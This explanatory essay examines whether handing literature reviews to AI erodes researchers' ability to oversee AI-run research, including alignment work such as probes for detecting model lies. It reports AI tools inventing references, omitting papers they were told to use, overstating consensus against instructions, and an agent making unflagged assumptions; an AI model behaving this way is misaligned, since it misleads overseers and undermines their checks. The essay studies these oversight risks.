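# Does Delegating Literature Review to AI Erode Researchers' Ability to Supervise AI Research?

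## What is being delegated, and what must a supervisor of AI research do?

A literature review is the work of finding, selecting, reading, comparing and summarising what others have published on a question. Researchers do it before a project to learn what their field knows, and in some fields they also publish reviews as standalone papers. They can now hand much of this work to large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) covered a paper that predicts large time savings but says human oversight is still needed.

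AI systems also do a growing share of the research itself. They write code, run experiments and draft papers, while people supervise by judging whether the work is correct and supports its conclusions, and by acting on that judgement. Supervisors who stop reading the literature may lack the knowledge they need to notice errors in the AI's research. This is most worrying in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to check that they do, because an unnoticed error there can make an unsafe system look safe.

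Suppose a researcher joins a team that builds probes to detect when language models lie. These probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is dishonest. She is new to the subfield, so she asks an AI system for a survey, and ten minutes later she has fifteen pages on eighty papers. She reads the survey but none of the papers. The next week an AI agent (a language model that works through many steps with tools) delivers a paper on a probe that picks out 97% of dishonest answers. The code runs and the statistics are in order. But every dishonest answer in the test data came from a prompt that told the model to lie, and no honest answer did, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. Three of the eighty papers describe this exact problem in their methods sections, but the survey gives only their accuracy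 scores. A gifted experimentalist might see the problem without reading any of the papers, but anyone who had read those three would probably look for it.

### The parts of a literature review

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines literature review as retrieving, synthesising and organising prior work. This work can be divided more finely into five tasks. Searching produces a list of candidate papers, and selecting determines which of them belong in the review. Extracting means recording the details of each study, such as its method, sample and result. Comparing those details shows where studies disagree and why. Judging means deciding how far to trust each study and what conclusions they support together.

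Researchers can hand over searching, selecting and extracting separately, and many do. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) lists abstract screening, study selection and data extraction among the tasks that language models already do in systematic reviews, which follow written rules about what to include. A researcher can check a search against papers she already knows, an inclusion against the written rule, and an extracted number against the page it came from. She is more likely to notice a paper that the model wrongly included than one it wrongly excluded, because only the included paper remains in the set she reads. Trinkenreich and colleagues cite evaluations in which models selected studies with moderate to high accuracy but still dropped relevant ones.

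Comparing studies is harder to separate from judging them, because somebody must first decide what to compare. In the invented case, the survey compared accuracy scores, but the table needed a column for where the dishonest answers came from, and recognising that takes some judgement. On judging itself, the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on AI-assisted academic search, reports that combining human and model ratings may improve simple checklist appraisal of studies, but that the benefit falls sharply when the appraisal depends on context. This fits the broader pattern that Kong and colleagues describe, in which AI does best on structured tasks with sources to rely on and an outside check.

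Giving the machine the first parts and leaving judgement to the person is the obvious way to divide the work, but the parts build on one another, so a person who delegates everything up to the comparison is judging a summary rather than the studies. Dull work such as screening three hundred abstracts by hand probably also gives a person a feel for a field's usual methods and failings, though this is an inference from how the work is done, not a measured effect.

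### What a supervisor does

*Position: AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard et al., 2026) reviews "AI Scientists", systems that automate some or all of the path from idea to manuscript. Most of these systems leave scoping, auditing and approval to people. In the most common design, a person supplies a research question at the start, evaluates the finished product at the end, and does nothing in between. OpenAI describes a similar role for its own staff in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They choose what to work on, pick out the ideas and findings worth following up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

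A supervisor has four jobs, and the literature matters differently to each. To choose a question, she has to know which ones already have answers. She cannot leave this to the agent, because Kong and colleagues find that even frontier models do not judge novelty reliably. Checking methods can mean reading code, since generated code sometimes runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. It can also mean knowing which methods have failed before. She must then ask whether the results support the conclusion. In the invented case, the probe does detect lies told on instruction, but the paper's title implies a broader result.

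Noticing what is missing is the supervisor's task that depends most on prior knowledge. Nothing in the text marks an absent control experiment, an uncited paper or an unstated assumption, so she has to compare the text with what she already knows. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that she uses it but cannot fully put it into words.

Emami and colleagues retell a case in which an expert did this. A complexity theorist, who studies how hard problems are for computers, used the model Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem that the theorist had never found time to publish. The model produced a plan and a draft, and expanded the proofs over eight rounds of prompting. Early on, the theorist saw that the draft lacked relevant prior work and a needed distinction between two versions of the problem, and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. Emami and colleagues argue that without that expertise,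 the same procedure would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. That is plausible, but it rests on a single success, and nobody gave the same draft to a non-expert for comparison.

A supervisor may not be able to rely on the agent to flag its own doubts. Emami and colleagues ran a small test on ten research tasks with an agent built on GPT-5-mini. They gave it a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to use the tool, but it did so only once across all ten tasks. Otherwise it tended to make assumptions, even when a critical resource was unavailable. When the instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its average score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without the tool. The only reply it received was an automatic prompt to continue, so we can't infer from the drop how real answers would have affected the score. GPT-5-mini is also far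 behind the best current models, so they may behave differently.

### How much research work people already delegate

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

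These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not shares of all research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could reflect better choices of task rather than better agents. The phrase "without human help" also excludes much of the work that succeeds. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

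The volume of agent work matters as much for supervision as the success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of four or more agents running at once. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent time. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can run for hours and produce very little to read, but the ratio still makes it hard to believe that anyone reviews all of the work closely.

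Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the share for August, and The Rundown AI adds that it was under 1% in February. Anthropic's definition closely resembles the fourth step on the scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At that fourth step, the human supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's measure, which is a reason to treat 26% as approximate.

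None of these numbers isolates literature work, but surveys and usage records do cover it, mostly for academic scientists. The largest survey, a white paper from Springer Nature and two Chinese institutions, drew more than 10,400 responses. According to a Chinese news report, *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026), nearly half of the respondents often use AI for gathering information and for editing. Use was lower for reviewing papers and deciding where to submit them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines behaviour instead of self-reports, using over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up by asking for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more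 expertise. All three authors work for OpenAI or under contract to it, and everyone in the sample had already signed up for the product. A lack of follow-up also does not necessarily mean that the output went unchecked, since a scientist may leave the chat and read the paper.

### The worry as four claims

Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, put the worry in its starkest form. Researchers are turning from creators into curators, they argue, and uncritical reliance on AI may leave them unable to identify technical errors. They call their own position intentionally exaggerated, an upper bound on the risk. It also runs together several claims which could be true or false separately:

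1. Delegating literature review reduces how much researchers read.
2. Researchers who read less know less about their field.
3. Knowledge of the field raises the detection rate, the share of the errors present in a piece of research that a checker finds.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

The argument needs all four. Researchers who delegate might still read as much as before if they spent the hours they save on the papers that matter most. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. The argument depends partly on whether that extra research is reading or experiments.

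Even if researchers read less, their knowledge may not decline. A good summary might teach as much as the papers, or more per hour, and many papers are not worth reading closely. Knowing the literature might also do little to help supervisors catch errors, if catching them depends mainly on patience, statistical training or a willingness to rerun the code. In the invented case, spotting the trap depends partly on general experimental sense. Finally, other safeguards might catch errors the supervisor misses. A second AI system could check the first, a colleague could replicate the result, or the team could keep one member who reads everything.

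Nobody appears to have run an experiment that follows working researchers through every step from delegated reading to missed errors. Much of the evidence comes from students, doctors and pilots, and each piece bears on one or two of the claims.

### Skill loss, failure to acquire skill, and automation bias

"De-skilling", the usual word for the harm, covers three different problems, which can be illustrated by the newcomer in the invented case and two imagined colleagues. The first is skill loss, a decline in an ability that a person once had. One colleague read the probe literature closely five years ago, has relied on AI surveys ever since, and no longer remembers the trap. The second is failure to acquire skill. The newcomer never developed the ability because a machine did the practice that would have built it. The third is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output,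 or its lack of warnings, despite evidence against it. The other colleague knows the trap and would name it if asked, but he approves the paper anyway because it looks finished and the agent flagged no problem.

All three people let the same error through, but a study would have to test for each harm differently. To detect skill loss, researchers would test the same experienced people without AI before and after a period of relying on it. That design cannot detect a failure to acquire skill. Researchers would instead have to compare newcomers who trained with AI to newcomers who trained without it, and a research apprenticeship takes years. Automation bias can appear within an afternoon and should disappear when people cannot see the AI's answer. An experiment that finds doctors miss more while an AI system is switched on therefore does not show that they have lost skill.

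The remedies differ as well. Regular unaided practice might preserve an existing skill. A newcomer needs training that includes reading whole papers, though this may slow their output in the first years. More reading would help little for the colleague who knew better. He needs a different checking procedure, such as writing down what could be wrong with an experiment before he sees the agent's conclusions.

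Emami and colleagues suspect that over-reliance will hurt junior researchers most, and the survey that 冯 describes gives some indirect support for this. About 48% of early-career researchers said they often use AI to gather information or to improve and edit papers, compared with about 34% of senior researchers. The question combines literature work with polishing prose, and heavy use is not itself a harm, but the researchers who have read the least seem to be delegating the most. Alignment research may be especially exposed. EconoTimes reports that the tally of contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, which the company linked partly to new hires and to staff moving over from other work. Some of those people will be skilled researchers who are new to the alignment literature, and an AI-written review is now the quickest introduction to it.

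## How good are AI literature reviews, and what do they get wrong?

What a newcomer loses by starting from an AI-written review depends first on the review's quality. Researchers' tests of AI review tools give widely different results, depending on whether a test measures breadth, completeness or judgement.

### How an AI review tool works

A language model can write a review from memory, but many of the references may not exist. Current tools therefore search first and then write, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) describes each step of one such tool.

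OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of about 250 words. It converts the researcher's question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and retrieves the 100 passages closest to the question. It adds results from a web search and a keyword search on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. A second model then reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The tool keeps at most three passages per paper, gives some weight to citation counts, and passes the top ten passages to the language model that writes the answer. That model drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to claims that lack them.

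The "deep research" agents that large AI companies sell follow a looser version of this procedure. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that collects evidence by alternating between searching the web and fetching pages, then writes its report from that evidence.

Errors can enter at every step:

- **Query.** The tool may read the question too narrowly. Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, collected failed searches from users of a university library's AI search tool. Most were broad questions that crossed fields with different vocabularies.
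- **Retrieval.** The tool cannot read what it cannot open. When OpenScholar's web search turns up a paper behind a paywall, the tool uses only the abstract.
- **Ranking.** Giving weight to citation counts favours well-known papers, so a recent critique may fall below the cut.
- **Reading.** The model sees passages rather than whole papers. In the invented case of the lie-detecting probe, a question about accuracy would probably bring up the passages that report accuracy and leave the warning in the methods section behind.
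- **Synthesis.** The model may state a finding too broadly or merge results that conflict.
- **Citation.** When the model adds a citation to a finished sentence, it is looking for a passage that fits a claim it has already made.

### What experts preferred

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues asked 12 PhD students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine to write 108 questions in their own fields and answer them from the literature without using language models. Each question and answer took about an hour. Sixteen experts, including the 12 writers, then compared human and AI answers to questions they had not written. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 51% of the time when it ran on a small open model, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without search only 32% of the time.

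Nature published the final version of the study in February 2026. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives the same preference rates and adds that the AI answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the human answers averaged 424. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the preference. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the AI answers to about the length of the human ones, and the judges still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, about as often as with the full-length answers. When judges explained their choices, they mentioned coverage more often than organisation, relevance or citations. Some also complained that the tool cited outdated or unrepresentative papers.

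These are impressive results for a system that costs a few cents per answer, but they don't show that AI writes better literature reviews than experts do. A 424-word answer is much shorter than what a researcher would write after months in a field. The judges also spent only about five minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to see that one answer covers more than the other but not to open the cited papers and check them.

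### A test against a known literature

Counting what a tool misses requires a complete list of what it should have found. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, whose search had found 102 articles containing the phrase. Eighteen discuss the plume in substance, and the other 84 mention it in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find as many of the articles as they could, and ran two of them again after logging in to a university library.

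| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles. This matters more than missing passing mentions, which does little harm. Gemini's count may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. The jump after login suggests that access was the main obstacle. Even free articles could be inaccessible: one publisher's website blocked Claude Code but not Codex. Together, the five tools also did worse on older articles, finding 78% of those from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

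Al Kalbani and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles but also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. They made far fewer errors when extracting quotations. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the source word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

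Each tool also wrote a synthesis, which two experts scored from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced it. Average accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3. For insight, the expert who had led the original review gave the tools between 3.2 and 4.2, but the other expert gave none of them more than 2.5. The prompt may partly explain the low insight scores, since it penalised unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation. The test covered only one topic, with one run per tool, and used models from July and August 2026. Newer models have already appeared.

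### When the model chooses the papers

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, examined how the choice of papers shapes a review. They gathered 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant, and Claude picked its own 31. Only six were on both lists.

Claude then wrote a review from each list, using the same prompt. The "push-button" review, based on Claude's own selection, was mainstream and politically neutral. The review based on the human selection was critical of the dominant theory and considered power and colonial history. The push-button review recommended future research on power dynamics and the experience of the Global South, although papers on the human list had already explored both. A supervisor who relied on this review might have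 approved a project to fill a gap that did not exist.

The human list is an imperfect benchmark. The two researchers agreed only modestly in their first ratings (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 out of 1), and the team judged the finished reviews itself. But the second review left out 11 of the 31 papers that Claude had been told to use, a fault that doesn't depend on subjective judgment. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers.

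### Which errors can a reader notice?

Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up. Asai and colleagues found that when GPT-4o and two Llama models answered without searching, 78% to 98% of the papers they cited did not exist, while OpenScholar invented none. Searching does not remove the problem entirely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that ten search tools and deep research agents gave as sources had probably never existed. With a link checker, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced their share of confirmed dead links to below 1%. In the Spanish plume test, Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five scored searches or the three syntheses.

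Even so, invented references keep getting into print. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were at the most recent conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a count in biomedicine, where the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of invented references at a computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year. They are still rare, but each one probably got through because neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up. Looking up a reference takes a minute and no expertise, so if people sometimes skip it, they are unlikely to be more careful with harder checks.

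Missing papers are harder to notice without knowledge of the field. Tay compared the AI search tool Undermind with published systematic reviews and found that it retrieved about 30% to 80% of the studies they included. Elicit, which now focuses on systematic reviews, reported 85% in February 2026 using Claude Opus 4.6. Tay also points out that such tools are designed to find a useful working set rather than every relevant paper, which is enough for many purposes. A reader who doesn't know the field can reduce the gaps by running several tools. The five tools in the Spanish plume test found 57 articles combined, while the best single tool found 42.

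AI summaries also overgeneralise findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. It looked for three changes: dropping a number or limit on who the finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. A summary might turn "the drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients studied" into "the drug reduces pain". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models stayed at 20% or below. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of full medical articles as in summaries written by experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

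The definition is strict because it counts a change of tense, which many readers wouldn't find misleading. The newest model in the test dates from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Still, this kind of error matters for supervision, because the title of the invented probe paper overgeneralises in the same way. A reader can spot the change in a summary by opening the original, but she first needs a reason to suspect the summary.

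Checking the numbers may not be enough either. Lahlou and colleagues describe a paper on Dutch farms that found nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating farms. Claude reported these figures correctly but used them to question whether market-based sustainability was viable, whereas the paper had used them to show that subsidies were essential.

Knowledge of the field helps most with disagreements that the review plays down. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. Some abstracts truly contradicted each other, and others only seemed to because the study conditions differed. On average, the models mistook 35% of the real conflicts for apparent ones, and 30% of the apparent conflicts for agreement. These averages include several small models. The two best models,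 GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified nearly four fifths of all questions correctly, even with their reasoning turned off or minimized.

The models did far worse when they had to settle a real conflict. Even after Zhang and colleagues told them that the conflict was real, the models reached the human reviewers' preferred conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of the failures, the model declined to pick a side. These answers counted as failures because the benchmark required a choice, but a reader who gets both sides at least learns that there is a dispute.

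The more worrying pattern is that AI reviews overstate how far the literature agrees. All three tools did this in the Spanish plume test, and one wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles repeat the mistake, so a reader who checked them would have found the error confirmed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a sound synthesis must distinguish consensus from repetition, which this one failed to do.

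### Is an AI review still better than reading a few papers?

Most of these tests compare AI with careful human work, but a busy supervisor may not have done careful work. If she would otherwise have read five papers, an AI review of eighty could leave her better informed. This is a serious objection to the worry about delegation, and some evidence supports it. OpenScholar's judges valued its coverage, and two agents found about 80 of the 102 articles when they had library access. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes a system that mapped the large and contested literature on high-temperature superconductors. The system recovered coherent links between proposed mechanisms, types of evidence and families of materials, which nobody could get from a handful of papers.

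Supervisors also relied on other people's reading long before AI. For *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who conduct or oversee animal research. Those in supervisory and regulatory work typically reviewed evidence that junior researchers or applicants had assembled, rather than searching for it themselves. The difference from AI is that a junior researcher who has read the papers can answer questions about them and remember a problem later.

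The objection seems right for choosing a research question, because a supervisor needs to know roughly what others have done, and a broad summary with some gaps is probably more useful for that than five papers. For checking methods, whether the objection holds depends on what the review contains. In the invented case, three of the eighty papers describe the trap. If the researcher had picked five of the eighty at random and read them closely, she would have had only an 18% chance of reading at least one of those three. She would probably have missed the trap that way too, but a survey of accuracy scores could not have warned her at all.

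A better request might have helped. Lahlou and colleagues got much stronger results when they asked for specific information from specific parts of a paper, such as the methods. They also argue that people need domain knowledge to detect most of the flaws in an AI review, and that this knowledge comes from the reading that AI was meant to reduce. Many of the errors above do take domain knowledge to detect, but a newcomer needs little expertise to ask how each method has failed before. An AI review that answers this question could well be a better source of warnings than five papers, provided that she takes in and remembers what she reads in a summary.

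## Do people learn less when AI does the reading and summarising?

An AI review can cover more papers than a researcher would have opened herself, but when she later judges a piece of research, only what she remembers can alert her to a problem. People usually remember material better when they have had to work on it. She could therefore receive a better survey than she would have written and still know less about her field than if she had written it.

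### Why effort might matter

Two well-established findings about memory support the worry that people learn less when AI does the reading and summarising. The generation effect is that people remember what they produce better than what they only read. Someone who completes the pair "hot – c___" will usually recall "cold" more easily than someone who saw the whole word. The testing effect is that trying to recall something strengthens the memory more than rereading it does.

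A common explanation is that memory depends on how deeply people process material. *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) reviews this idea before describing its own experiment. A reader who draws inferences from a text and connects it to what she already knows has more ways to recall it later. Reading alone is the most passive way to learn. Paraphrasing or picking out key points takes more work, and explaining, questioning and connecting ideas takes even more.

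Reviewing the literature by hand demands a lot of this work. To decide whether a paper belongs in a review of lie-detecting probes, a researcher has to keep the review's question in mind and judge the paper against it. To compare two probes, she has to remember how one team tested theirs while she reads about the other. Then she has to put the comparison in her own words. An AI tool does all of this for her, and she reads the result. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI use, includes an experiment in which students who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of what they had just written than students who wrote without one.

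Some of the effort teaches very little, though. A researcher can spend hours removing duplicate records and formatting references without understanding probes any better. If learning depends on deep processing, delegating the search for papers should reduce her learning less than delegating the work of comparing them, although no experiment described below tests the two separately.

Using AI does not always mean avoiding effort, since AI can also give people more to do. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a study in which learners retained 89% of the material when they had practice questions written by a language model, and 73% when they had no practice at all. The benefit may therefore come from the practice rather than the AI.

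### The illusion of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. A fluent summary is easy to follow, and it is natural to mistake following an explanation for being able to give one. Readers who have learned little may therefore not notice, and so see no reason to go back to the papers.

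In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) describes spending hours asking AI systems for explanations and comparisons while working on a thesis, and coming away with a vivid feeling of having done research but unable to explain or use the material independently. The paper proposes a simple model that treats perceived and actual knowledge as separate quantities. Fluent and novel answers raise perceived knowledge. Actual knowledge rises when people synthesise, recall or explain, and falls when the AI does that work for them. Nobody has fitted the model to data, and the assumption that actual knowledge falls is a strong one, because letting an AI write a summary may teach a person nothing without reducing what she already knows.

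Adhikari also cites an experiment by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to rate their own knowledge more highly, as if having access to information were the same as knowing it. An AI answer might strengthen this effect because it is a finished explanation rather than a list of links.

A supervisor's mistaken belief that she understands the literature could do more harm than the gaps in her knowledge. The newcomer in the invented case could ask a colleague who works on probes to look at the agent's paper, and she is more likely to ask if she realises how little she knows.

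### Reading a summary instead of the text

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, tested what happens when an AI summary replaces a text. They analysed results from 195 people aged 18 to 22, who each worked through five passages from the ACT, a US college admissions test. Participants read one passage without any AI tool, saw only a GPT-4 summary of another, and had an outline or one of two chatbots for each of the other three. Immediately after each passage, they answered its ten official multiple-choice questions and could not look back at the full text.

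Etkin and colleagues divided participants by their score on the passage they had read without AI. The stronger readers scored 82.5% on that passage and 66.5% after reading a summary. The weaker readers improved from 44.9% to 55.4%.

This way of dividing people exaggerates both changes. Some participants do well on a ten-question quiz partly by luck, and they will tend to score lower on the next passage whatever tool they use. People who had bad luck will tend to improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Etkin and colleagues also divided participants by their earlier scores on the SAT or ACT, which avoids the problem:

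| Group | Score after the full passage | Score after the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher SAT or ACT scores | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Lower SAT or ACT scores | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Had taken neither test | 62.1% | 56.8% |

The weaker readers' gain has disappeared, and all three groups did worse with the summary, although the drop was statistically significant only among the stronger readers. Across all 195 participants, the average fell from about 69% to 62% with the summary. It was 68% and 71% with the two chatbots, which participants used alongside the full passage. The loss therefore seems to come from not having the text rather than from using AI.

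Some loss was almost inevitable because the questions were written for the full passage, and nobody can answer a question about a detail that the summary left out. The experiment therefore measures missing content at least as much as weaker memory. A supervisor can fill the gaps in a survey by making a more specific request, but that will not help much if she forgets what she reads.

### What people remember days or weeks later

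Kreijkes and colleagues tested memory more directly by letting everyone read the full text. They analysed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven English secondary schools. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, they all used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to help them understand and learn it. For the other, about half only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took a test they had not been told about.

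Pupils remembered more from the passage they had taken notes on. On factual questions, they scored 10.8 out of 20 after taking notes and 8.8 after using the chatbot. On questions that required connecting or inferring ideas, they scored 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12. The pupils who combined notes with the chatbot did only slightly better than with the chatbot alone, scoring 9.7 against 9.0 on the factual questions. Pupils spent a minute or so longer when they took notes, but time spent did not predict their scores, so it does not seem to explain the differences.

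Pupils' opinions did not match their results. They rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking for understanding and learning the text, and 42% preferred it, compared with 27% who preferred notes. This looks like an illusion of understanding, but the evidence is mixed, because pupils did not rate their own performance significantly higher after using the chatbot.

Kreijkes and colleagues found that taking notes helped more than using a chatbot, but they did not include a group that only read the passages, so their results don't show that the chatbot did any harm. Chatbot users might remember more than people who read the passage once, which is how busy researchers probably read many papers.

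The length of the delay before testing can change which method looks better. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 92 university students in South Korea study three unfamiliar subjects (the solar system, statistical sampling and database systems) on separate days. Each student used textbooks for one subject, Google for another and ChatGPT for the third. On a nine-question test at the end of each session, students did better after using ChatGPT than after using textbooks. They also seemed to work just as hard with ChatGPT, since their average effort per question investigated did not differ significantly between the three sources.

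Two weeks later, students answered the same questions in a new order, and this time they had retained less from ChatGPT than from the textbooks. The difference was significant only when Yang and colleagues combined all three subjects. This is not a strong result, but it is a reason for caution about the many experiments that test people on the same day they study.

Two features of the experiment probably favoured the ChatGPT group, which makes its weaker retention more notable. Yang and colleagues switched off keyword search in the textbooks, so students had to page through them. They also required everyone to write down their questions and answers while studying, which may explain why the ChatGPT users did not become passive.

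### AI summaries compared with web search

Without an AI survey, most researchers would search the web and skim some of the pages they found rather than read a textbook. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, that compared this kind of searching with AI summaries.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the designs. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary. This rules out the possibility that the AI users simply received worse information. A third experiment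 compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries.

People who learned about a topic from AI summaries spent less time learning, and reported learning fewer new things, than people who used web search. They also put less thought into the advice they then wrote, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic, found the advice based on AI searches less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

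These experiments are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they measured learning indirectly. Melumad and Yun looked at what people said they had learned and the advice they wrote, but did not test their knowledge. As Hedrih points out, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so someone who knew just as much but cared less could have written a shorter answer. The self-reports also fit poorly with the illusion of understanding, because people who used AI summaries said they had learned less, so at least in this setting they seem to have noticed the difference.

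Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, also compared language models with search engines, among students researching a scientific question. Like Melumad and Yun, they concluded that the models reduced mental effort but made the research shallower. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected the same result but did not find it. They assigned 194 people to research a debated question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, then explained their own position. The groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or in the quality of their reasoning.

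This is useful contrary evidence because Yu and Karatoprak Ersen preregistered their predictions and measured what people could write before and after using the tool. It does not show that the two tools are equally good for learning. With about 97 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, close to the gap Kreijkes and colleagues found between notes and the chatbot on factual questions. It could easily have missed a smaller difference. Most people already know some arguments about school uniforms, so participants had less to learn than they would in an unfamiliar scientific field. They also took the test immediately afterwards.

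The chatbot users in this experiment spent more time with their tool than the search users did, whereas Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less. The harm may therefore come more from stopping early than from the format of the answer. If so, researchers who question an AI review at length may avoid much of the harm, but those who use one to save time probably won't.
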